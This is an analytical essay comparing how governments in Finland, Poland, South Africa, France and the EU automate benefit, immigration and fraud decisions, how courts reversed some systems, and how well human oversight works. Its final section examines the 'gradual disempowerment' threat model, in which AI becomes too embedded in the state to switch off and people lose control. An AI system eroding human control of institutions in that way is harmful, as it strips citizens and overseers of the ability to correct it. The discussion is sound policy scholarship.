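Most of the automated decisions would have been favourable, so much of the harm from the delay probably fell on people with clear cases, who waited for an official to approve what software could have approved at once.

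### What the Finnish law of 2023 allows

Other Finnish agencies were already automating decisions without a general law. Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025), in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, name the tax administration and Kela, the social insurance institution, as typical users, because both make large numbers of routine decisions. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who oversees public authorities, criticised the tax administration for making only the "owners" of a process liable, an arrangement much like the one in the immigration bill.

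Parliament passed the general law in spring 2023. It followed the committee's objections, but the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, the bill behind it, gives its purpose as making automated decisions possible. As Mäntylä and colleagues describe the result, an agency may fully automate a decision under these conditions:

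- The case needs no individual consideration, or a person has already done that part.
- The software follows rules that people wrote. Machine learning may not make the decision.
- The agency documents the rules clearly enough to prove that they are lawful, and records how it made sure that they do not discriminate.
- The agency tests the system, monitors the quality of the results and records who is responsible for each task.
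- With very few exceptions, a person handles any request to reconsider the decision.

Employees who are not civil servants carry the same criminal liability as civil servants when they do this work.

For the housing claimant whose brother sleeps at her flat, an official would have to judge whether she lives alone. A model trained on old files could not make that judgment, but it could probably advise the official, because the ban covers only full automation. Once the official had decided, software could calculate the benefit and issue the decision. Germany's section 35a also excludes decisions that involve discretion but, according to Mäntylä and colleagues, leaves room for systems that learn from data.

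Finland's ban on machine learning would not have stopped Australia's Robodebt, which used simple income averaging. The duty to document rules well enough to prove their legality might have stopped it, since government lawyers had already found the averaging unlawful.

Agencies also have some freedom to decide which cases need no individual consideration, and researchers cited by Mäntylä and colleagues warn that it isn't always obvious whether a law's wording allows discretion. The law also doesn't limit automated decisions to approvals. Privacy International's *Joint Statement* (2026), which several campaign groups signed, reports that Kela makes fully automated decisions in at least 23 circumstances, including the cancellation of some benefits, which is rung 5.

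Finland restricted the kind of automation more than the amount, and agencies continue to adopt it. One modest example is the State Treasury (Statskontoret), which introduces automated decisions for claims against the state in *Införande av automatiserat beslutsförfarande vid skadeersättningar som grundar sig på statens skadeståndsansvar* (2026). The Treasury decides about 1,600 such claims a year, and the automation covers the clear and simple ones.

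In August 2022, while the general law was still in preparation, the interior ministry also revived the immigration plan, circulating a new draft so that the Immigration Service could settle simpler matters "as efficiently as possible" (IEU Monitoring, 2022). This time applicants could ask for a free review of an automated decision.

### Attempts to loosen the Finnish rules

The ban on machine learning may not last. In December 2025 Finland's justice ministry set up a study of AI in administrative procedure (Oikeusministeriö, 2025). An interim report with examples from agencies is due by the end of 2026. The ministry will then consider whether to propose legislation, but it has not committed to loosening any rules.

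A bill from the Finnish Government (2026) goes further, but it covers advice to the public rather than decisions. It would encourage agencies to use automation and AI for advice, partly to make the agencies more efficient. They would have to check that the advice is lawful before introducing a system and while using it. The government wants the law to take effect on 1 January 2027 or soon after. Advice can affect outcomes too. If a chatbot wrongly tells a claimant that she does not qualify, she may never apply, and then there is no decision to review.

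Kela's access to data has also widened, which the 2023 limits on automated decisions do not prevent. Since January 2026 it has been able to obtain a person's financial data from banks and tax authorities without consent, if it cannot otherwise decide and has reasonable cause to suspect fraudulent or insufficient information. Kela must notify the person first. Privacy International objects that the law does not define what counts as reasonable suspicion.

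### Poland: three profiles for the unemployed

Poland's labour ministry began work on profiling in 2012, when more than two million people were registered as unemployed. In 2011, fewer than 13% of the unemployed had received help from an active labour market programme, such as training or subsidised work. About 90% belonged to groups with legal priority, so job centres could choose almost anyone for the few places. Local governments had run the job centres since 2000, and the ministry could not simply instruct them.

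Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) report in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that politicians argued profiling would make spending more rational, standardise the service and still tailor help to individual needs. The ministry also wanted to regain control over who received help. Increasing the programmes' funding would have addressed the shortage directly, but this was politically and economically difficult.

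From 2014 every job centre used the same software. It took eight answers, such as age and education, from existing records, and a clerk entered the other sixteen during an interview. Each answer or combination of answers scored between 0 and 8 points. The software added the points into two totals, one for a person's distance from the labour market and one for readiness to work. It multiplied the totals by fixed coefficients and compared the results with fixed cut-offs to recommend one of three profiles.

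The ministry had decided in advance how many people each profile should contain. It tested versions of the formula on pilot data until the proportions matched its target, and later changed the target without telling the public. The last column of the table gives the shares that HIIG, a German internet research institute, reported in January 2018.

| Profile | Help and duties | First target | Later target | Reported share |
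|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Job placement and, if justified, some other services | 20% | 15% | 2% |
| II | The widest choice of programmes, with more duties and penalties | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| III | No duty to look for work, but almost no programmes | 20% | 15% | 33% |

Polish law required the help to suit each person's needs. But the ministry did not statistically estimate anyone's chances of finding a job, so being placed in profile III did not mean that a person was unlikely to benefit from training. According to HIIG's figures, profile III also included more than twice as many people as planned.

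Some of the scoring conflicted with other laws. The questionnaire asked what people would do to improve their chances, and counted willingness to work without a contract as a good sign, although the Labour Code requires a written contract. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry and the employment services had made many such choices, mostly before parliament passed the law, whereas Bovens and Zouridis would expect programmers to have made them.

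### How often clerks overruled the computer

The clerk made the final decision, which puts the system on rung 3. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, citing a 2022 study by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, report that clerks corrected fewer than 4% of profiles.

Clerks had to justify their choice of profile only when it differed from the computer's recommendation. The British enforcement tool IPIC had the same built-in bias towards agreement. The low rate of corrections is still weak proof of automation bias, because clerks may have thought most of the profiles acceptable. Some also chose interview answers that would produce the profile they wanted, so they had no need to record a correction. The rate therefore understates how much clerks influenced the outcome, but it still gives little reason to rely on their formal power to overrule the computer.

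Unemployed people in Poland had no right to appeal against their profile, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The ministry kept the profiling formula secret, arguing that people would adjust their answers if they knew it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a watchdog group, obtained the formula only after an administrative court ruled in 2016 that it was public information.

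### How Poland ended profiling

*The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, by the Polish Commissioner for Human Rights, sets out the complaint that led to the end of the scheme. The Commissioner, an official who can challenge laws in that court, objected that the act allowed job centres to use personal data without adequate guarantees. In 2018 the Tribunal agreed that the rules were unconstitutional, because only a statute could determine which data the job centres processed and the minister had listed them in a regulation. The questionnaire added to the problem because, in the Tribunal's words, it "develops or specifies them, and therefore modifies them".

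This was a narrow legal ground. The Tribunal did not have to decide whether the profiles helped anyone find work or whether the savings justified the loss of help. Parliament could have moved the list into a statute, but as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out, the formula would still not have matched the law's purpose. Instead, the government withdrew profiling in 2019. It had inherited the scheme from its political rivals, which may have made it easier to give up.

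Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after a pilot of a few months. Polish profiling ran nationwide for five years, so its end is much better evidence that officials can take a task back. Ending it was probably easy, because the clerks who conducted the interviews were still in their jobs and had used their own judgement before 2014. People in profile III bore a heavier burden during the five years it ran. In 2025 Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur still gave the scheme's dates as 2014 to 2019, which suggests that it had not returned.

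### South Africa: bank checks for the poorest

In May 2020, South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant of R350 a month for adults who had lost their income in the pandemic. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checked applicants' details against bank information and government databases on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid.

The government extended the automation through amendments. In August 2021 it moved appeals online and barred people from adding evidence. In April 2022 it brought the grant under ordinary welfare law and accepted only online applications. If the databases and the bank check disagreed, the bank check prevailed. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes the grant as the country's first large fully digital grant programme of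 its kind. The grant began as an emergency measure and remained in place, as did the identity checks in New York.

Suppose a woman has no income, and her sister sends her R700 to buy school shoes for a nephew. The bank check counts the R700 as income above the later limit of R624, so the system refuses her. On appeal, she cannot submit a message from her sister explaining the payment. This is rung 5 on the scale, and she has no real chance to reach a person who could correct the mistake.

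Between March and April 2022, approved applications fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, which Gaffley attributes to the digital process. But total applications fell in almost the same proportion, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and the share approved stayed at about 69%. Approvals therefore fell because fewer people applied, not because the checks became stricter. The online form may have deterred some people, but the government had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 in April. It raised the limit to R624 after Black Sash, a civil society group, sued and the parties settled.

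### The High Court rejects the efficiency argument

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants went to court in 2023. The National Treasury defended the system, arguing that online applications reduced fraud, that no other method could prove people's income as reliably as the bank check, and that the state should not have to refit SASSA's offices for a less efficient process.

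In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala accepted that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud and waste, but rejected rules meant to keep it within budget by excluding eligible people. He held that the online-only rule and both automated checks were unconstitutional, and allowed applicants to submit new evidence on appeal. He also ruled that income means money someone receives regularly from work, business or investments, so the R700 for the shoes would not count.

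The judge based his ruling on the rights to equality and social security. SASSA let people apply for other grants in person, and he found no good reason to treat these applicants differently. He asked whether the rules were reasonable instead of going through the stages of the proportionality test. Under South African precedent, the government has to explain its choice and the alternatives it considered. The Dutch court in the SyRI case had left that burden largely to the claimants.

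The evidence on errors was bad for the government. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date, and SASSA had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. The claimants cited a 2021 report by SALDRU, a research unit, which suggested that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. At R350 a month each, those rejections would save the state about R19 billion a year, which an agency could wrongly count as an efficiency gain.

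Parts of the judgment look vulnerable. Twala attributes an "ulterior purpose" to the online form and the database check, but relies heavily on their exclusion of eligible people, which the government may not have intended. The judge also offered no replacement for the two checks, and without them the regulations leave SASSA with a questionnaire and the applicant's own declaration. The Treasury argued that, without the bank check, the grant would in effect go to everyone who asked.

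### The appeal

In March 2025 Twala gave the government leave to appeal because the case was complex and serious, according to allAfrica. In South Africa an appeal ordinarily suspends such an order, so SASSA could continue the checks despite losing. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The judges asked whether the online system unfairly excludes people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough. The claimants said the databases wrongly excluded 33% of people and 99% of appeals failed (both figures from allAfrica, 2026).

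The government warned that carrying out the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year, but removing the automated checks could account for only part of that. The government has estimated that 18.3 million people fall below the income limit, and paying all of them R370 a month, the amount since April 2024, would cost about R81 billion. The order also requires the government to plan for a larger grant and a higher income limit, which probably accounts for much of the rest. The Treasury disputes that it should have budgeted for so many people, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*.

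Opening SASSA's offices to applicants and letting officials review disputed bank deposits would cost far less than R81 billion. The larger expense would be the grants for people who were already entitled to them. If the appeal judges accept the Treasury's total as the cost of reversing the automation, they will make reversing it look much harder than it is.

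## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The South African government says that taking work back from software would be very expensive, though it was quite cheap in Amsterdam. The table lists the main cases. The rungs are approximate because agencies rarely disclose how closely officials follow a system, and a dash means no prominent objection is on record.

| Case | Rung at launch | Latest position | Reason given | Main objectors | Reversed? |
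|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, student grants | 1 | 5 | Uniform handling of many cases | – | No |
| Netherlands, SyRI | 2 | Ended; other data linking continues | Catching fraud | Rights groups, a union, a court | Partly |
| Amsterdam, Smart Check | 2 | Officials | Fewer investigations, savings | Benefit recipients' council | Yes |
| Michigan, unemployment fraud | 5 | 3 or lower | Missed fraud | Claimants | Yes |
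| New York, unemployment fraud | 2 or higher | Same rung, more people | Fraud in the pandemic | State comptroller, over records | No |
| Illinois, health plans | 4 | Same rung, more people | Placing people who choose no plan | – | No |
| Los Angeles, Washington State, Allegheny County | 2 | 2 | Better targeting | Critics of Allegheny's score | No |
| Australia, Robodebt | 5 | Ended | Savings | Tribunals, government lawyers | Yes |
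| Australia, job seekers' penalties | 5 | Partly paused, partly resumed | Enforcing job-search duties | Ombudsman, outside lawyers | Not lastingly |
| Germany, tax assessments | 5 | 5 | Economy, modernisation | – | No |
| Germany, migration offices | 1–3 (planned) | Bill in parliament | Workload, staff shortages | Welfare and rights groups | Not yet law |
| Britain, visa sorting | 2 | 2 | Lower costs | Two campaign groups | For fifteen months |
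| Britain, asylum summaries | 1 | 1, with fewer checks | Caseworkers' time | Open Rights Group | No |
| Canada, visitor visas | Close to 4 | Same rung, more people | Growing numbers | Applicants in court | No |
| Finland, immigration | 4 (proposed) | General law allows fixed-rule systems | Efficiency | Constitutional Law Committee | Blocked, then allowed with limits |
| Poland, profiling of the unemployed | 3 | Officials | More rational spending | Human rights commissioner | Yes |
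| South Africa, relief grant | 5 | 5 | Preventing fraud | Two campaigning organisations | Ordered, under appeal |

If each launch counts as an advance, advances outnumber lasting reversals by about four to one. Most agencies made their biggest move on the day they launched, when a task went from an official straight to rung 2 or rung 5. Including launches is fairer, since handing over a task is an advance whenever it happens, though this count includes some systems too new for anyone to have had a reason to end them. If only changes after launch count, reversals are more common than advances, which would cast doubt on the ratchet hypothesis. Four systems ended or moved down the scale for good (Smart Check, Michigan's automatic fraud decisions, Robodebt and Polish profiling), and only the Dutch student grants office clearly moved up.

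The systems that survived mostly expanded to cover more people. New York, Illinois, Canada and the British visa service did this without giving the software more power over each case. The four systems that ended were all used to detect wrongdoing or ration help. No agency in the table has abandoned software that mainly approves clear cases, perhaps because people who get their visas early have no reason to sue.

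### What the sample leaves out

These cases are well known because something went wrong or because someone sued, so they can mislead in more than one way. Suppose 100 agencies each adopt a system. Ten of the systems cause scandals, and agencies end five of those. Managers quietly drop nine of the other 90. A researcher who knew only about the scandals would conclude that half of all systems end, when the figure is 14 in 100. She would also think that ending a system takes a lawsuit, although most of the 14 ended without one.

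The well-documented cases therefore probably overstate both how often systems are harmful and how often they end. These cases also make reversing a delegation look harder than it usually is. Some reversals outside the table were quick. In August 2020, Britain's exam authorities abandoned a grading algorithm within days of a public backlash over its downgrading of thousands of students' results. Oregon dropped a risk score for child abuse cases in 2022.

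Nearly all the countries in the table also have independent courts, active journalists and laws on access to information. A similar system elsewhere might run for decades without anyone outside the agency learning how it works.

### Whether anyone is left to do the work

A task is hard to take back from AI if the people who knew how to do it have left, and they can leave quickly. The workforce of the IRS, the US tax agency, fell from about 102,000 to about 76,000 in the first half of 2025, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the agency.

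The government cut these jobs as part of reductions across the civil service, not because software had made the employees redundant. While the cuts were under way, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that better technology, including AI, would help to keep up tax collection. The staff losses came first, and automation was the proposed remedy. Australia's Centrelink had also shed experienced staff before Robodebt. The efficiency of the software did not start the process, but staff losses can still leave an agency dependent on software, because an agency short of auditors has less choice about using it and fewer people who can tell when it is wrong.

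None of the four lasting reversals depended on replacing staff who had left. Amsterdam's caseworkers and Poland's job centre clerks were still in their posts, and Michigan still had examiners. Australia did not need replacements to stop sending out unlawful debts. These cases are therefore little guide to returning a task to officials when none has done it for ten years. The Dutch student grants office would be a test, but nobody has tried to bring its old assessors back.

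Officials who return may also find that the files no longer contain what they need. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi's study of SISFOH, the system Peru uses to assess household poverty and decide who qualifies for support. The system classifies households using administrative data. Cordella and Gualdi argue that such a system changes how the state defines need, as well as how fast it delivers help, and that it must stay open to revision. If a form asks only for what the software can process, an official who takes over the file years later has little else to go on and would have to change the form as well as judge the case.

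### A French experiment that grew

Governments often introduce a contested system as a trial. In December 2019 the French parliament approved a three-year trial that allowed the tax and customs authorities to collect what people publish on online platforms and search it automatically for signs of fraud. One sign might be photographs of daily life in Lyon posted by someone who claims to live abroad.

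The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, examined the plan before it took effect. It accepted that the collection interfered with privacy and might discourage people from expressing themselves online, but it upheld most of the plan because fighting tax fraud is a constitutional objective and the law contained several limits. The authorities could use only freely accessible content, which excluded pages that required a password or registration. They could not use facial recognition or start proceedings against anyone based on the automated search alone.

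The Council struck down one use the law would have allowed, an automated search for people who had failed to file a tax return even after a formal demand. The tax office already knows about these failures, so the Council saw no need for the search. Here the Council applied the necessity test in its most useful form, by considering what the software added to what officials already knew.

Four years later, parliament extended the experiment by two years and widened it to content that anyone can see after registering for an account. This relaxed one of the limits the Council had relied on. The expiry date did force parliament to vote again, which the German migration bill would not do. But by then the authorities had already built the tools and wanted to use them on more material.

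Among the other trials, Canada's two pilots became a worldwide system, and Britain expanded its asylum summaries after a small test. But Amsterdam ended Smart Check, and Australia's disability agency abandoned its chatbot. Amsterdam had set out beforehand what its model should achieve and measured whether it did. Without such a standard, it is hard to judge a trial a failure, and renewing it is the easiest course when it expires.

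### How far the EU has loosened its rules

Legislators can also change a limit that gets in the way, as the European Commission proposed to do with Article 22 of the GDPR. EU governments have kept the general right in that article but accepted the looser rule for contracts. The June 2026 draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) adds in its explanatory text that a firm with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive. The necessity test for contracts would therefore no longer consider a decision by a person, which is the alternative that matters most to the people affected.

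The draft keeps the separate exception that public authorities rely on, including its requirement for safeguards. The governments also kept the existing definition of personal data in their October position, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Commission had wanted to narrow that definition, which might have taken some coded files outside the GDPR when the body holding them could not identify anyone.

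A less noticed change, to people's right to ask an agency for the data it holds about them, could affect claimants more. Such requests are often how people discover that software played a part in their case. The June draft would let organisations refuse requests that abuse this right, such as those deliberately intended to burden public authorities. An agency would have to show reasonable grounds for calling a request excessive, but it might still accuse a campaign group of abuse for encouraging hundreds of claimants to ask at once.

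None of this is final. The European Parliament still had no position on 25 October 2026, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026).

The changes to the AI Act are already law. The Act's duties for high-risk systems include human oversight and, for public bodies, an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system, as Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards were late, as the law firm Cooley reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers migration and access to essential services, the fields many of the cases here come from.

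Systems already in use are exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, under the wording in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A benefits agency that launches a system in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years without these duties, while one that launches a month later would have to comply from the first day. This gives agencies a reason to rush a launch, and then to leave a flawed system alone, since a thorough redesign would end the exemption.

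The delay does not quite fit the idea that legislators rewrite limits to suit the systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press notice on its vote in June, presents the changes as a way to help companies while keeping the main provisions. The 2030 deadline was in the original act and has not moved. Britain's new law on automated decisions is a better example, because the British government argued that the old rule discouraged useful automation.

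### When checking becomes a formality

Most of the laws discussed so far rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by giving flawed systems a respectable appearance. An agency can blame mistakes on the official who signs, who can in turn blame the software. Green proposed that before using a system, an agency produce evidence that its form of oversight works and let the public review that evidence.

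His review predates the spread of language models in government, but its findings fit the Polish clerks' behavior well: they changed fewer than 4% of profiles. That low rate could also mean that the clerks agreed with most of the recommendations.

A low rate of corrections can also arise because officials can overrule only a limited number of recommendations, a situation that *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models mathematically. Each override may use up a scarce place in a housing programme or draw a manager's attention. An official who knows this will save her overrides for the cases where they do the most good, even if she never trusts the software too much.

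Suppose a caseworker has two cases left this week and can overrule the computer's recommendation only once. In half of all cases, the recommendation is the best choice. In the other half, overruling it would spare a family either two or ten weeks of homelessness, with equal probability. Saving the override for the second case would therefore spare a family three weeks on average, which is half of six. She should overrule the first recommendation if that would spare ten weeks, but if it would spare only two, she should accept the recommendation, even though she knows it is worse, and save the override for the second case.

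In general, with τ cases left and k interventions in hand, she should intervene if the gain is at least

*V*(τ − 1, *k*) − *V*(τ − 1, *k* − 1),

where *V* is the total welfare she can expect from the remaining cases. The expression is the value of still having one more intervention later on.

If all the gains double, to four weeks and twenty weeks, the value of waiting doubles too, so she intervenes exactly as often as before. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad family of distributions. How often she intervenes depends on the shape of the distribution, such as whether a few cases matter far more than the rest, and not on how much is at stake overall. So when an agency starts to use software for more serious decisions, officials who act sensibly under a fixed budget may overrule it no more often than they did for trivial ones, which makes a steady rate of corrections poor evidence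 that oversight is keeping up.

The data accompanying the model come from homelessness services in St. Louis, where no algorithm was advising the caseworkers. The researchers inferred a standard rule from past assignments and counted departures from it. Departures towards a type of housing were more common when people had recently moved out of it. Departures also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The evidence is descriptive, but it supports the idea that officials use their judgement more freely when they have the capacity to act on it. If that is right, staff cuts and full programmes would weaken oversight even if officials stayed alert.

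### People and an algorithm in child protection

The best evidence against this gloomy view comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a randomised trial in a large Colorado county with social workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Teams of about five meet to hear the details of a call, look up the family's history and agree on what to do. They investigate roughly 30% of reports.

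The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. It was trained on about 500,000 earlier records and relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. Its inputs did not include the caller's new report. The tool did not recommend a decision, which puts it on rung 2, and the workers were free to ignore the score.

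For 17 months the researchers randomly assigned households to two groups. Teams could see the scores for families in one group but not the other, and families that came back later stayed in their original group. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The researchers then compared the children's hospital records from across the state. Hospital records matter here because they show injuries, such as broken arms, that don't depend on who chose to investigate, while the agency's own records partly reflect its own decisions.

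| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of access to the score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index of harm | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Hospital admissions with an injury, per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The third result is the most striking, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. None of the six types of hospital visit in the index individually fell by a statistically significant amount at the usual 5% level, though all six estimates were in the same direction. The trial found no clear effect on later reports or foster care placements, but it was too small to rule one out.

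The workers used their own judgment as well as the scores. They investigated about as many families as before, and children with high scores were no more likely to get a visit. The gain came from choosing better among families at every level of risk. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led teams to discuss what had changed in a family instead of reconstructing its history. A child with a long file gets a high score even when the new call concerns something trivial and there is nothing to investigate. The law still requires a visit after a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no file and therefore a low score.

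The score and the workers each seem to have reduced disparities that the other would have produced. Teams without the score investigated Black children with low predicted risk far more often than other children with similar scores, and this difference largely disappeared when teams had the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that a rule based only on the algorithm would have led to disproportionate surveillance of Hispanic and low-income children, which the workers avoided. Both findings are tentative, because the trial included only 170 Black children and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. The comparison with full automation is also calculated rather than observed, since letting the algorithm alone decide families' cases would have been unlawful and impractical.

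The county is also richer and whiter than the United States as a whole. Even so, the study shows that human oversight can be real, and its design suggests why. The workers had information that the software lacked. They knew what the score included and left out, and they had practised on examples before the trial. They decided as a group, and disagreeing with the score took no extra work. By contrast, officials using Britain's enforcement tool IPIC and those in Polish job centres had to write an explanation only when they disagreed with the software.

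The score also saved the teams no measurable time in the trial. Their discussions were about as long with it as without it, and the number of investigations stayed the same. An agency that adopted the tool to cut staff would remove the people who made it work. The result therefore supports using algorithms to improve decisions more than to reduce their cost.

### Do the savings arrive?

Agencies usually report how much faster a single task has become, as with Canada's 87% for routine visa files and Britain's 23 minutes per asylum interview. There is no particular reason to doubt that these tasks got faster. The net saving is harder to find. It depends on who checks the software and how much work it takes to correct its errors.

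If a system saves 20 minutes per case and correcting a wrong decision takes three hours, about as long as the slowest corrections took in Denmark, the agency breaks even when one case in nine goes wrong. Few systems make that many errors, so on this simple measure most would save time overall. But the agency corrects only the errors that come to light. If one in five of the people affected complains, the agency would still break even on paper with 56% of its cases decided wrongly.

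Reported savings are least trustworthy where the appeals process is weakest. Robodebt looked profitable until the government had to repay the money. New York announced $36 billion in savings without keeping the documents that would support the figure. In Amsterdam, the savings disappeared when someone tested the model, but finding the problem then cost the city far less than finding it later would have.

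A tool can also have benefits that don't appear in the agency's accounts. If the Colorado children had fewer injuries, hospitals and families gained, while the child protection agency spent as much as before. Grimon and Mills cite an evaluation of a similar tool elsewhere in the United States. That evaluation found that teams took slightly less time, but it was too small to show whether children fared better. A finance ministry that compares only staff hours would prefer the second tool.

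The evidence does not show that savings are generally an illusion. German tax offices and the Dutch child benefit scheme handle enormous numbers of simple cases, which would surely cost more to process by hand. Savings seem most plausible where the rules are clear and the data are reliable, and most doubtful where software replaces an inquiry into disputed facts.

### Safeguards that made a difference

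The rulings with the widest effect came from challenges to a system's rules. In the Netherlands and South Africa, organisations could sue over the legislation without waiting for someone to contest an individual decision. Poland's human rights commissioner could take the law directly to the Constitutional Tribunal. An individual appeal matters to the person who wins it but rarely stops a system. In Australia, tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, but the agency kept using it. Canada's Federal Court also reviews refusals one at a time.

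Even in the broader challenges, no court examined how a system had grown or compared the remaining safeguards with those that existed before the first step. Finland's Constitutional Law Committee came closest to doing so when it told the government to stop automating one field after another until it had considered a general law.

The Finnish committee also shows that an independent check before launch can be effective if the government has to obey it. The Dutch Council of State and data protection authority raised major objections to SyRI in time, but parliament could ignore them, and a court reached a similar view only six years later. The AI Act's assessment of fundamental rights is weaker than either check, because the public body that wants to use the system carries it out. Kastanas and Pavlidis also point out that a tool outside the high-risk list is exempt from these duties even if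 an agency uses it in a way that seriously affects people's rights.

People also need to know that an algorithm contributed to a decision before they can challenge its use. French law requires authorities to tell them how far it contributed and which data it used, even if it only assisted an official. Such a rule would cover tools like Britain's asylum summaries, which applicants are not currently told about. It adds little to the cost of a decision, but an agency that cannot explain its own software would struggle to comply.

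Expiry dates guarantee another debate, but the French experience suggests that a debate is not enough unless the law also specifies what the trial must achieve to continue. Amsterdam's test worked because the results came out before the city had built other systems on top of the one it was testing, and because the alderman was willing to write off half a million euros. The city had also not yet dismissed any staff, so it could act on the results at once.

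Keeping some staff in practice need not use up the savings. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases a year and each takes an official half an hour. Deciding them all by hand takes about 31 full-time officials. If the agency automates the work but sends a random 5% of cases to people who do not see the software's answer, it needs fewer than two. Like the random checks in German tax offices, this would reveal the software's mistakes and keep officials in practice. But if the agency stopped trusting the software, two people could not take over all the cases. It would need to recruit and train 29 more, and until they were ready it would have to let a backlog grow or keep using the software.

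## Does this path lead to a lasting loss of human control?

An agency that has lost most of its trained officials can recruit new ones, even if that takes years. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment concerns an irreversible loss. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast it with the more familiar fear that an AI system suddenly seizes power. In their account, people can lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system rebels, because all three depend on them less and less.

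For the state, the argument has four premises:

1. States serve their people partly because people vote, and partly because governments depend on them as workers, taxpayers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. AI that does their work weakens this dependence.
3. Governments have incentives to use AI in this way even if nobody wants citizens to lose influence. Administrative efficiency is one of them.
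4. The losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another and could become permanent.

The argument relies heavily on the second half of the first premise. Elections could continue after AI had replaced most workers and officials, but a government would have less to fear from ignoring voters. Today, a government that orders something outrageous needs thousands of people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse.

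*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a similar process. At first, AI writes emails and handles administrative tasks. Later it supervises whole departments, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually AI, like a power grid, becomes too disruptive to switch off. People lose control through "small, apparently sensible decisions, each justified by time saved or costs reduced". This is the ratchet hypothesis on the largest possible scale, but the passage is a scenario and gives no examples of the whole process happening.

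### Testing the premises

Michigan provides some evidence that officials' reluctance can protect people. Staff there had hesitated to find fraud, whereas the software made at least 20,000 false findings. But officials are an unreliable check. Senior officials in Australia misled others about the legal problems with Robodebt, and the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents even though it still had plenty of staff who could have objected.

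The cases also give rough evidence that a government's need for people is not the only reason it serves them. Welfare claimants usually pay little income tax and most visa applicants abroad cannot vote, so both groups have very little leverage. Legal rights still gave them some protection. Courts in the Netherlands, Poland and South Africa ruled against the systems, and Britain's Home Office gave up its visa streaming tool before a court had heard the campaigners' case.

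However, the harshest systems mostly targeted such groups. German taxpayers, whose money the state needs, got random checks by officials and a field on the tax return that they could fill in to have a person handle it. Australian benefit recipients got a debt letter and had to look for payslips that could be more than five years old. The two countries have different laws, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the first premise. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that judges can protect the weak only while the government obeys court rulings, and that a government may obey partly because it cannot risk angering everyone else.

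The cases cover only part of the argument for the second premise. The Dutch student grants office came to need fewer people, but none of the cases shows a state that needs fewer taxpayers. That would require AI to replace a large share of workers throughout the economy.

An invented example shows why a government might not see this as a problem. Suppose a state raises €60 of every €100 from taxes on wages and €40 from taxes on companies. If AI halved wages and doubled company profits, the state would collect €30 and €80. Its total revenue would rise to €110, but wages would supply only 27% of it. A strike would then threaten a much smaller share of the budget.

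The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing as stated, because people could own shares in the companies that profit or live on the taxes those companies pay. The best reply is that both kinds of income depend on the state continuing to enforce property rights or make payments, and people who no longer work have fewer ways to put pressure on it. Recipients of South Africa's relief grant are already in a similar position. They had to go to court over rules that kept many eligible people from getting the money.

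The third premise has more support. Most of the agencies gave savings, speed or fraud detection as a reason for automating. But the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues depends on competition nearly forcing organizations to act on such reasons. A company that refuses to use AI may lose its customers, and an army without it may lose a war. A benefits office has no competitor, and Germany's agencies have made little use of full automation despite an estimate that sharing data could bring large savings. The pressure on these agencies comes from budgets and backlogs, which politicians can relieve without automation.

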